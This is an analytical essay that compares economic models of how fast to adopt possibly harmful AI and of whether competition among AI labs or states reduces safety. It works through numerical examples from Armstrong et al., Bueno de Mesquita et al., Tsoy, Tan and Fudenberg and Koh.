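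Economists also disagree about how fast to adopt a technology that may prove harmful. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) advise going slowly. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024; published in Economic Policy in 2025) finds that faster adoption can be better. Gans attributes the difference mainly to how society learns about harm.

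In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. There may be a disaster in store, in which case the new technology will turn out to have very harmful uses. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, whether or not anybody uses the technology. If the disaster does come, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. A planner should let a sector adopt the new technology when

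extra output today > μλη × (the loss from being stuck with it).

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it arrives if so, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back.

In the numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors could not switch back, and the yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The two technologies start out equally good, but the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent. Under the rule, no sector adopts the new technology for about 18 years, and it takes a little over 40 years for every sector to adopt it.

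If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and so would the right-hand side. All sectors would then adopt the new technology as soon as it pulled ahead, which in this example is immediately. Learning by waiting therefore does not justify any delay on its own in this model. If one in 20 sectors could not switch back, adoption would begin within four years and finish after about 15.

Gans compares two ways of learning, both when the planner can reverse adoption and when it cannot. "Lab learning" does not require anyone to use the technology. "Learning by doing" does, so more use in the first of the model's two periods makes it more likely that any harm comes to light before the second.

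Suppose that using AI everywhere for one period brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3. The second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. With learning by doing, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI. With lab learning, that chance is 50 percent. An optimistic planner puts the probability of harm at 30 percent, which makes AI barely worth using. A pessimistic planner puts it at 35 percent, which makes AI not quite worth using. The manuscript's formula for the last row below contains an algebra error, so the figures come from maximising the manuscript's payoffs directly.

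| How the planner learns | Is adoption reversible? | Optimist's use in the first period | Pessimist's use in the first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Either | 100% | 0% |
| In the lab | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the lab | No | 0% | 0% |
| By using AI | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By using AI | No | 59% | 46% |

A planner who learns from lab research whether AI is harmful, and who can reverse adoption, makes the same choices as one who learns nothing. If adoption can't be reversed, an optimistic planner waits. If adoption is reversible but learning requires using AI, a pessimistic planner adopts it everywhere to find out whether it is harmful.

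How society learns therefore explains why Gans finds a reason to hurry, but not why Acemoglu and Lensman find a reason to wait. Their reason requires some adoption to be irreversible. In that case, the optimist slows down under either kind of learning, though only to 59 percent if learning requires use.

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary for general readers, omits the condition about reversibility. According to the summary, "there is no reason to delay" if people can learn about harms only in the real world, but the optimist in the last row does have a reason to delay.

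Different uses of AI may belong in different rows. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to stop using chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning. They also think people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans replies that tests outside the market can miss how people respond, as when a social media algorithm looks harmless at first but changes behaviour once many people use it.

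A chatbot in schools may be both hard to withdraw and hard to judge without real pupils, which puts it in the last row, where the best choice is a partial rollout. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a newspaper-style article for non-economists, Gans (2024) accepts that AI's effects are likely to be difficult to reverse and recommends small-scale experiments rather than a pause. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that regulators first choose between immediate release and a trial in a restricted setting, then decide after any trial whether to release or withdraw the system.

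Trials are less attractive if early use itself makes a disaster more likely, a possibility that Acemoglu and Lensman leave for later work. The size of the harm also matters. Gans mainly considers job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can observe and then respond to. If the harm is human extinction, there may be no second period in which people can use what they learned in the first.

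## Why models disagree on whether competition reduces safety

The conclusion people usually quote from economic models of AI is that competition makes AI less safe. Several models support this, and one from October 2026 appears to contradict it. In this literature, "competition" can mean the number of rivals, how much each rival minds losing, or whether firms decide separately or together. A model can give a different answer for each meaning, so two papers with opposite headline results may not disagree.

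### Teams that gain speed by giving up safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the oldest of the three models below. N teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

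A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e = 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Nobody gains from AI arriving sooner, since speed only affects who wins, so the teams' combined payoff would be highest if they all chose full safety.

In the simplest case, teams do not know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth about AI research, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If all the teams choose the same safety, each wins with probability 1/N. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing to a rival. But its own AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε if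 it wins, or ε/N on average. It stops cutting when es/μ = 1/N, so

s = μ/(eN),

or full safety if that number is above 1. With full enmity and μ = 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5 and five choose 0.2. A team in a crowd will probably not win, so it will probably not suffer from its own carelessness, while a small cut in safety improves its chances as much as ever.

Enmity lowers safety because it makes winning worth more, and people in any contest give up more for a bigger prize. The effect of extra teams is also a textbook result, from auction theory. Suppose antique dealers submit sealed bids for a cabinet. Each knows only what it is worth in their own shop, and the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. A dealer who values the cabinet at x and wins with a bid of b gains x − b, and the others get nothing. In the AI race, a team with capability x that wins with a score of b has a safety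 of x − b, which is also its expected payoff. At full enmity, the other teams get nothing.

When the dealers' values are spread evenly from zero, each of N dealers bids (N − 1)/N of their value. Two dealers keep a margin of half the value and five keep a fifth. The formula for teams that know their own capability but not their rivals' is

s = x/(1 + e(N − 1)),

again up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity this is x/N, the dealer's margin.

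A given team therefore chooses less safety when it has more rivals, but the danger also depends on which team wins. These are the probabilities of disaster from the paper's formulas when enmity is 0.5:

| Range of capability | Teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
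| 0 to 1 | 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% |
| 0 to 5 | 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 0 to 5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 22% |
| 0 to 5 | 10 | 0% | 17% | 38% |

Armstrong and colleagues point out an exception, in which going from two teams to five cuts the risk by more than half. It occurs with the wider range, when teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two. The exception no longer holds by ten teams, because having that many competitors leads even strong teams to take risks.

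Reducing enmity also lowers the risk less than one might hope. With two teams whose capabilities range from 0 to 1, and each team knowing its own capability, the risk is 67 percent at full enmity and 56 percent at half. It approaches 33 percent as enmity approaches zero. Even well-meaning teams keep racing because a weak team that took more care would sometimes lose to a still weaker, more careless team. Few readers would guess from the premises that so much risk remains, so this is a better candidate for a substantive result than the general advice to reduce enmity.

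### What rivals know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that information makes the race more dangerous. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ, and the enmity between teams, e. It chooses the highest safety at which the second team would gain nothing by overtaking it, which is Δ/e, so a leader who is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. For example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4. The second team could win only with a safety below 0.2, and it already expects a payoff of (1 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.2 from letting the leader win.

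According to the paper's abstract, the danger increases as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. The table shows that this holds only under certain conditions, which the paper gives later. Teams are always safest when they know nothing about capabilities, but when the range of capability is narrow and enmity is moderate, teams that know every team's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

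Auction theory helps to explain why public knowledge of capabilities can add danger when enmity is full. In the dealers' auction, the winner's average margin is the same whether or not the dealers know one another's values. The same holds in the AI race, so when capability ranges from 0 to 1, the risk with two teams is 67 percent in both cases. If capability ranges from 0 to 4, the average margin is still the same in both cases, at 1.33, but the risk is 8 percent when capabilities are private and 23 percent when they are public. Safety is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so a margin of 3 makes the winner no safer than a margin of 1. Public knowledge produces more large margins, where the excess above 1 adds no safety, and more small ones. The margin is below 1 in 44 percent of public races, compared with 25 percent of private ones.

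The result does depend on another assumption, that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this with a race between two states in which a state whose score is ahead by d has odds of exp(md) to 1 of winning, where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins about 73 percent of the time if m is 2 and almost always if m is 20. As m grows without limit, this rule approaches the one in the older model.

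If two states with full enmity learn that they are exactly level, each chooses a safety level of 2/m or 1, whichever is smaller, where m is the decisiveness of the race. Safety is 0.1 at a decisiveness of 20 and 0.5 at 4, and at 2 both states choose full safety. Learning that a race is close is therefore much less dangerous when luck plays a large part in the outcome than when the smallest lead decides it.

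News that a race is not close makes states compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one. They find that this effect outweighs the extra competition caused by news that a race is close, unless decisiveness is high, so public information is usually safer than private information. They also let the loser's carelessness contribute to a disaster, and find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of the responsibility grows. Safety is then partly a public good, to which everyone contributes too little.

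The claim that learning about rivals raises risk is therefore an assumed result, because an equally plausible rule for who wins can reverse it. The more careful claim, that learning about rivals raises risk in decisive races and lowers it in others, is substantive, because someone who accepted both effects could not have known which was larger without solving the model. It also suggests checking how reliably the leading AI developer at one date has stayed ahead at the next, on which there may be evidence.

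### One pool of resources, more firms

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the chance that AGI causes what they call doom, but slows its arrival. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes the model as a static race in which firms or a planner divide the resources once. Doom harms every firm, including any that stayed out of the race. When Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare few firms with many, they keep the industry's total resources fixed, so each of ten firms has a tenth of the pool.

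In this model, splitting the pool of resources among more firms shifts it toward speed, which makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Firms expect to gain from AGI below a critical market size, but above it they race even though they expect to lose. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on which side of the cutoff the market is on.

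A small illustrative model, which is not the paper's own, reproduces all of this. Each firm puts a share σ of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. If it reaches AGI first, the chance of doom is σ. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, and doom costs every firm 1. One unit of resources spent wholly on speed would bring AGI after a year on average, and firms discount the future at 5 percent a year. The expected payoff of firm i is then

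(σᵢ(1 − σᵢ) − Σσⱼ²) / (k + Σσⱼ),

where both sums include every firm and k is 0.05 divided by the resources of one firm. The first term is the chance of a safe win, the second is the shared loss, and the bottom line allows for how long everybody waits. In equilibrium all N firms choose the same σ, which solves

(3N − 1)σ² − (N − 1 − 4k)σ − k = 0.

The table gives the chance of doom once AGI arrives, under three assumptions about resources:

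| Firms | Pool of 0.3 split equally | 0.1 for each firm | 1 for each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 20.7% | 11.6% |
| 2 | 22.7% | 23.2% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 6 | 27.4% | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| 10 | 28.3% | 29.9% | 30.9% |

Risk rises with the number of firms in every column, so the fixed pool changes the size of the effect here but not its direction. Going from three firms to ten adds 3.3 points if they share the pool and 4.9 if each newcomer brings its own 0.1. Risk rises because of two textbook forces, the externality of a shared disaster and the contest to be first. It would rise for the same reasons if more companies raced to drill into a gas field where a blowout would ruin them all.

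In other models, the modeller's choice of what to hold fixed can matter more. Gan finds that adding labs makes each lab race harder if the industry's hazard stays the same, but that labs may put a smaller share into research if each new lab adds its own hazard.

### The cutoff and the change of sign

In the small model, the cutoff is at three firms. With two firms, each expects to gain from the race. With six firms that have 0.1 each, every firm expects to lose 0.12. A firm that dropped out while the other five carried on would lose 0.21, so each firm stays in. If all six stopped, they would lose nothing.

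Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, gives the same explanation for the choice in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school. A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure, so this is a textbook result if we assume that nobody can escape the harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds that firms may race even when the expected value is negative.

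It is harder to explain why the effect of more resources changes sign as the number of firms grows. In the last two columns of the table, giving each firm ten times the resources lowers the risk from 23.2 to 20.8 percent with two firms, leaves it unchanged with three, and raises it from 28.1 to 29.2 percent with six. With two firms, each expects to gain from AGI, so it wants AGI sooner even apart from wanting to beat the other. Ten times the resources will bring AGI soon anyway, so the firms have less reason to hurry and can put a larger share into safety. With six firms, each expects to lose and so welcomes delay. But when AGI will come soon anyway, holding back delays it little, so the firms hold back less.

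Whether more resources make the race more or less dangerous depends on the number of firms. A reader who accepted all the premises might not have predicted this, since resources can be spent on either speed or safety. Nor is it obvious in advance that the effect should reverse exactly where the race becomes a bad bet. The result is therefore substantive by the definition used here.

However, the result depends critically on two assumptions. One is that a catastrophe harms firms that did not cause it. If it harmed only the firm responsible, a firm could always make the race worth entering by being careful enough. The small model would then have no cutoff, and extra resources would lower the risk for any number of firms. Most readers will accept this assumption when the catastrophe is human extinction, so it does little to weaken the result.

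The other assumption, that the chance of doom depends on the share of resources a firm spends on speed, is more doubtful. It makes a rich firm and a poor one equally dangerous if they split their resources in the same proportions. Suppose instead that safety depends on the amount spent on it, and that each unit adds 100 percentage points to the chance that AGI is safe, up to certainty. When each firm's resources double from 0.5 to 1, four firms that do not discount the future then cut the chance of doom from 64 to 27 percent. They expect to lose from the race both before and after the increase, so extra resources help even above the cutoff. The benefit of some safety work, such as running a fixed set of tests, probably depends on the amount spent. Other work, such as checking every new system a lab trains, may have to grow with the effort the lab puts into capabilities.

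The finding that extra resources can work in either direction seems to be a real discovery, but the claim that the direction changes exactly at the cutoff depends on how money turns into safety. The position of the cutoff is also uncertain. In the small model it is 2 + 1/L firms, where L is a firm's loss from doom divided by the value of winning. The cutoff falls from 12 firms when the loss is a tenth of the value of winning to 2.1 when the loss is ten times that value.

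Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them so that they have room for both safety and new capabilities. In the small model, this support helps when there are two firms but does harm when there are three or more if doom is much worse than winning is good. Restricting computing power has the opposite problem, since it would make two firms more dangerous.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see promise in commitment devices, because rivals should slow down when one firm credibly does. In the small model they do, but only slightly. If one of three firms with 0.1 each cuts its speed share by one percentage point, each of the others cuts its share by about a tenth of a point. Rivals slow down in the contest because a slower firm is easier to beat without hurrying, but how much they slow down has to be measured.

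### Firms that pay for their own accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market rather than a race. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer wrong advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine, and the provider bears none of the loss. The paper covers ordinary mistakes of this kind, not catastrophes.

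The provider first decides how much safety training to do and negotiates its fees with the firms. Each firm then decides how much training to add, and finally how much to sell. If z is the total amount of safety training behind a firm's chatbot, the firm's cost per sale is

a + b/z^β,

where the second part comes from accidents that more training would prevent. A firm that does some of the training itself chooses

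z = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the price of a unit of training and A is the profit a firm loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit.

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from the others. The firm counts those customers as a gain, but they are only a transfer within the industry, so firms that coordinated to maximise their joint profit would use the same formula with a smaller A. With five firms and a product similarity, γ, of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, a firm's own A is 3.7 times the industry's, and competing firms do more safety training than would maximise their joint profit.

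Tsoy also compares the firms' choice with the level that maximises market welfare, which adds the benefit to customers from what they buy. The table sets β to 1 and γ to 0.8, and counts the choice of two competing firms as 100:

| Firms | What competing firms choose | Best for industry profit | Best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 77 | 107 |
| 5 | 80 | 42 | 73 |
| 10 | 62 | 24 | 53 |

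Each row supports the paper's conclusion that competing firms invest more in safety than they would if they decided jointly. But safety falls from each row to the next as the number of firms rises. The market has a fixed number of customers, so a firm with more rivals sells less, has fewer accidents to prevent, and has less reason to invest in safety. In this model, competition improves safety if it means firms deciding separately rather than jointly, but reduces safety if it means having ten firms rather than two.

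Total safety may eventually stop falling as firms are added, because the provider's safety training improves every firm's chatbot at once and each new customer gives it more reason to invest. Once the provider does more training than the firms would have done themselves, they stop training and total safety starts to rise with the number of firms. This fall and rise is perhaps the most informative result in the paper, since both effects are easy to accept but it takes the algebra to find when one outweighs the other. The result depends on a single provider serving every firm.

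The provider may still train too little, because it recovers only part of the benefit through fees and the firms keep the rest. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power and charges by subscription, the firms also train, and the value of the provider's data to them grows with the square root of the amount. The provider then collects about a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry.

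Both of the paper's main conclusions would hold without AI. For example, competing courier companies that pay for what they break will spend more on padding than a cartel would, because careful couriers win business. A padding supplier that keeps only half the benefit of better padding will invest too little in developing it. Both are textbook results, the first about taking customers from rivals and the second about investments that partly benefit others.

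Judged by market welfare, the table shows too much safety with five firms, 80 against 73. But this measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to the people who suffer them, which Tsoy handles separately. If preventable accidents harm customers or bystanders in ways the firms never pay for, and this unpaid harm is more than about 22 percent of what the firms do pay, five firms do too little safety training.

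### Changing one assumption at a time

The three models differ as follows:

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do the players choose? | Each team chooses its safety, and less safety means more speed | Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety | The provider and the firms choose how much safety training to do |
| Who bears the harm? | Every team, but at full enmity the losers have nothing left to lose | Every firm, in the race or not | The firm whose chatbot failed |
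| Do users reward safety? | The model has no users | The model has no users | Yes, through the firm's reputation |
| Does more safety help a firm beat its rivals? | No | No | Yes |
| What stays fixed as rivals are added? | The range of capability | The industry's total resources | The number of customers |
| What is the benchmark? | The probability of disaster | The risk of doom, and welfare | Industry profit and market welfare |

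The models do disagree when joint profit is the benchmark. Competing teams and firms choose too little safety in the two races and too much in the market for chatbots. In all three models, players want to gain at their rivals' expense. That leads them to favour speed in the races, where the fastest wins, and safety in the chatbot market, where the safest wins.

Whether competition produces too much or too little safety can depend on who bears the harm. Suppose that people who hear of one agency's bad advice stop trusting every agency's chatbot, so that the five agencies share the cost of each accident equally. An agency's extra care then lowers its rivals' costs as much as its own and wins it no customers. With β = 1 and γ = 0.8, and nothing else about the market changed, the agencies go from 1.9 times the amount of safety that is best for the industry to 0.45 times. Safety falls below the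 best amount when they share more than about 77 percent of the cost.

Even if users paid for safety, adding firms to the race models could still reduce it. As in the earlier toy model of a lab, the reward for safety would have to grow fast enough with the number of firms to offset each firm's shrinking share of the harm.

The models disagree less about the number of firms than their headline results suggest. In all three, a typical newcomer makes the existing players less careful. The exceptions arise because the winner of a bigger race is likely to be a stronger team, or because a common supplier takes over the safety work. A regulator may also struggle to set the number of firms. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) finds that only the most competitive teams enter a winner-takes-all race that requires costly research, so a rule excluding weaker teams might exclude only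 those that would not have raced anyway.

An AI company can be in more than one of these situations. Its business customers may leave if its chatbot gives bad advice, while a catastrophe caused by its most advanced research would harm everyone. More competition could make the company more careful about the chatbot but less careful about the research.

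## Checking surprising results about whether danger stops a race

In some economic models, competitors stop racing once the race becomes dangerous enough, as most people would expect. In others, the size of the danger makes no difference, and in at least one, more danger can keep them racing for longer. A reader can check a surprising result like these by finding the step in the argument that produces it and relaxing the assumption behind that step.

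### How ruin drops out of the decision

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan of Macquarie University imagines two countries that could each deploy an AGI. Deploying the system costs I, and the system is safe with probability π. A safe system is worth V to the country that deploys it and, in the simplest case, nothing to the other. An unsafe one costs each country D. The country that deploys first therefore expects

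πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other expects

−(1 − π)D.

The expected ruin, (1 − π)D, is in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. The country therefore prefers to go first whenever V is above I/π, no matter how bad D is.

Suppose that I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 1,000. Each country wants to go first as soon as V passes 12.5. If it compared deploying with a world in which nobody deploys, it would wait until V reached 262.5, where the prize covers the expected ruin. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where countries deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. The firms in the static race of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are in a similar position when the market is above its critical size.

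Tan also proves that the suicide region widens as D grows. Doubling D to 2,000 raises the upper edge of the region to 512.5 but leaves the lower edge at 12.5, so the countries deploy in exactly the same circumstances as before. The extra danger makes deployment a worse bet for them, but the wider region is easy to misread as a sign that they are keener to deploy.

The cancellation depends on the second line's assumption that if a country holds back, its rival deploys at that same moment with the same chance of ruin. Holding back then does nothing to reduce the risk. A risk that people face whatever they do gives them no reason to choose one action over another, just as the risk of a bus crash is no reason to prefer one seat if all the seats are equally dangerous. The cancellation is therefore a textbook result that adds little to the premise that ruin strikes both countries equally whoever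 deploys.

To relax the assumption, let q be the probability that the rival also holds back. The country then deploys only if V is above

(I + q(1 − π)D)/π.

If q is just 0.1, the threshold in the example triples to 37.5, and it now rises with D. Delay alone would also matter, because in Tan's model more research makes a system safer. If research raises the probability of safety from 80 percent in the fourth year to 86 percent in the fifth, and holding back makes the rival wait that extra year, the delay is worth more than 60 to each country, or six times the cost of deployment.

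The size of the danger cancels out only if the country also thinks the two systems are equally safe. Suppose it thinks its own system is 80 percent safe and its rival's is 79 percent safe. The one-point difference is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to the country, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so it will deploy for any prize, however small. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". If the country instead thinks its rival's system is 81 percent safe, the difference discourages deployment, and it waits until V reaches 25.

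Tan's remedies follow from the same algebra. A penalty that only the deploying country pays appears in one line and not the other, so it does not cancel. Sharing the prize makes going first less attractive, but in this example the loser would have to get about 49 percent of it for the countries to wait as long as a planner who counted both their losses. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for years, the leader would again take the ruin into account. Tan warns that monitoring could also lead a country that is behind to rush out an unsafe system when it sees the leader getting close.

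### The same ruin with a rival who might pause

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, reaches the opposite conclusion. As Tan summarises it, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Root likewise finds that adding cumulative risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation. Tan attributes the disagreement with the RAND report to timing, since its players choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's players assume the rival is already racing.

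A single small game can produce both conclusions. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states either race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause to make it safe. In a simplified version, the states are equally capable, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs each state C. A state that races against a pausing rival wins nine times out of ten. Each state's expected payoff is then:

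| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| Race | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, pausing is better once C is above about 2, or twice the value of winning. If the rival races, which is the right-hand column and Tan's case, most of the ruin is the same whether the state races or pauses. It therefore cancels out of the comparison, and pausing is better only when C is above about 22. Between those values, each state does best by copying the other, so racing together and pausing together are both equilibria. Racing could always beat pausing only if the cancellation were complete, so that no catastrophe would be bad enough to make a state pause against a rival that races.

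Roussel and colleagues also find that when one state is ahead, it may pause because it is likely to win anyway, while the state behind races because the leader's caution gives it a chance to catch up. They conclude that the range of conditions favouring a pause looks limited now but is growing, because people increasingly see a loss of control as damaging.

### A race that stops in year 15

In the games above, each player chooses once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance side by side until each chooses to stop permanently, and each immediately sees if the other stops. The danger of a catastrophe depends on the more advanced firm's technology and lasts until both firms have stopped. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits.

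Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profit by 30 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 20 percent a year, and the hazard in year t is 0.02t. Consider a firm whose rival has already stopped. By continuing, it raises all its future profits at a rate of 30 percent a year and risks losing all of them at a rate of 0.02t. It gains until the two rates are equal, so it stops when

0.30 = 0.02t,

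which is at t = 15. The firm's discount rate makes no difference, because impatience shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

By year 15 the cumulative hazard is 0.01 × 15² = 2.25, so the probability of a catastrophe by then is about 89 percent. If the two firms jointly chose one date on which both had to stop, they would also take into account the harm they do each other. Their profits would grow by only 30 − 20 = 10 percent a year, so they would stop in year 5, with a cumulative risk of about 22 percent.

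A pessimist might expect two competing firms to go beyond year 15, since each would hate to stop while the other carried on. Fudenberg and Koh prove that they never do in any equilibrium. The proof uses backward induction, the same method as in the governess's story:

1. Suppose one firm has stopped by year 15. The other now gains at most 30 percent a year by continuing and faces a hazard of at least 30 percent, so it stops too.
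2. Suppose both are still going in year 15. Each knows from step 1 that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop at once, which ends the danger.
3. The best that a firm could hope for by continuing is that its rival's technology stays frozen. Even then the hazard would outweigh the gain, so it prefers to stop.

In this example, the firms do not stop any earlier either. A firm that stopped in year 10 would lose some of its profit to its rival, which would continue to year 15.

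In this model, then, danger does deter the firms. If the hazard were twice as high at every stage, 0.04t, they would stop halfway, at t = 7.5, and the overall risk would fall from 89 to 68 percent. The result differs from Tan's because of step 2. When one firm stops, its rival stops too, whereas in Tan's model a country that holds back only lets its rival go first.

The gap between 22 and 89 percent depends on the benchmark, so it is not simply the effect of competition. The 22 percent is for a pair of firms that must advance together. A firm with no active rival would continue to year 15 too, because its own progress would still be worth 30 percent a year. An owner of both firms would also continue to year 15, or very nearly, if allowed to freeze one at the start and push the other ahead, since one very advanced firm earns far more than two moderately advanced ones. Competition does push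 the technology further than a lone firm would when a rival's progress makes a firm's own progress more valuable, as in some of Fudenberg and Koh's other examples.

### Delay and doubt

Step 2 requires the rival to see the stop at once and respond rationally. Fudenberg and Koh relax both assumptions. In their main example, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25 percent, the discount rate is 10 percent and the hazard is 1 a year. Both firms would be much better off if both stopped immediately. If a firm's current yearly profit is 1, the present value of its expected profits is 10 when both stop now, about 1.2 when both race forever, and about 0.7 when it stops and its rival never does.

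Suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. In the meantime the firm that stopped loses ground, and the danger continues because its rival is still racing. If the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium. For this to happen in the example, the average delay has to be at least 15 years. With an average of one year, stopping first is worth about 4.7, roughly four times as much as racing forever. Even with short delays, each firm would prefer the other to stop first, so both keep racing for a while past the point where they should have stopped. The expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as detection gets faster.

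Doubt about the rival does more damage. Suppose that each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational, and otherwise expects it to race forever whatever happens. The table shows what two firms that are in fact rational will do, depending on the average delay:

| Average delay | Is it stable for both to stop at once? | Is it worth stopping first? | What two rational firms do |
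|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Yes | No | Either both stop at once or both race forever |
| 1 year | No | No | Both race forever |
| 1 month | No | Yes | Both race forever at most 38% of the time |

Faster detection at first makes things worse, because a firm loses less by waiting to see whether its rival stops. Suppose both firms have agreed to stop today, but one considers continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Waiting protects it from stopping alone if its rival is irrational, but prolongs the danger for nothing if its rival is rational. With a three-year detection delay, the expected loss from waiting is 0.44 and the expected gain is 0.40, so the firm stops as agreed. With a one-year delay, the expected loss falls to 0.26 while the gain stays the same, so neither firm stops, because each is waiting for proof that the other has.

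Once detection is fast enough, a firm can safely stop first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow. In this example, the average delay must be below about seven months. As detection gets faster, transparency therefore undermines an agreement to stop together before it makes stopping first safe.

How much this matters in practice depends on how much the firms trust each other. With these numbers, faster detection does harm only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7 and 12 percent. If each puts that chance at 50 percent and the delay is one year, two rational firms race forever less than 2 percent of the time. Little trust is needed because a hazard of 1 a year makes racing almost suicidal. If the hazard were 0.6, barely above the gain from progress, the harmful range would be roughly 34 to 42 percent, which is easier to imagine between real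 rivals. The finding is substantive because few people would guess that better monitoring could destroy an agreement, but it holds only for a narrow range of beliefs.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each active firm adds to the danger, so that when one firm stops, the other faces less risk and has more reason to continue. If the two firms in the earlier example together produced a hazard of 0.02t and one alone produced half that, the proof would guarantee only that the race stops by year 30, instead of year 15. If firms could start again after stopping, the backward argument would fail. The threat to resume could keep a race going past year 15 or make firms stop earlier.

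### When the danger outlasts the race

In the variants described so far, stopping ends the danger. In another, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that the hazard stays at whatever level the most advanced technology has reached, even after both firms stop. This is like the hazard in Gan's model that builds up for as long as a system is in use.

A firm that stops now keeps its profit but has to live with the hazard. The hazard adds to the discount rate, so a steady profit is worth that profit divided by r + λ, where r is the discount rate and λ the hazard. Continuing raises profit, but it also raises the hazard for good. The firm stops when its proportional gain in profit is no more than

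λ′/(r + λ),

where λ′ is the speed at which the hazard is rising.

A hazard that is high but flat (λ′ = 0) cannot stop the race, because the firm faces it whether or not it stops. Tan's cancellation works the same way, except that there the danger comes from a rival instead of from technology that already exists.

To see how the level of the hazard matters, suppose that it starts at 1 percent a year and grows at a rate of 50 percent a year, that the discount rate is 5 percent, and that a firm's own progress still adds 30 percent a year to its profit. The table gives the latest year in which the race can end:

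| Hazard in year t | If stopping ends the danger | If the danger remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01e^(0.5t) | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| Twice as high | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.05 higher in every year | 6.4 | 5.4 |

Adding five percentage points to the hazard in every year shortens the race if stopping ends the danger, but lengthens it from 4.0 years to 5.4 if the danger remains. Firms that already face a serious risk of ruin have less of a future to protect, which Fudenberg and Koh call a "nothing left to lose" effect. In the formula, adding a constant to λ has the same effect as adding it to r, so the extra background danger makes the firms behave as if they were more impatient.

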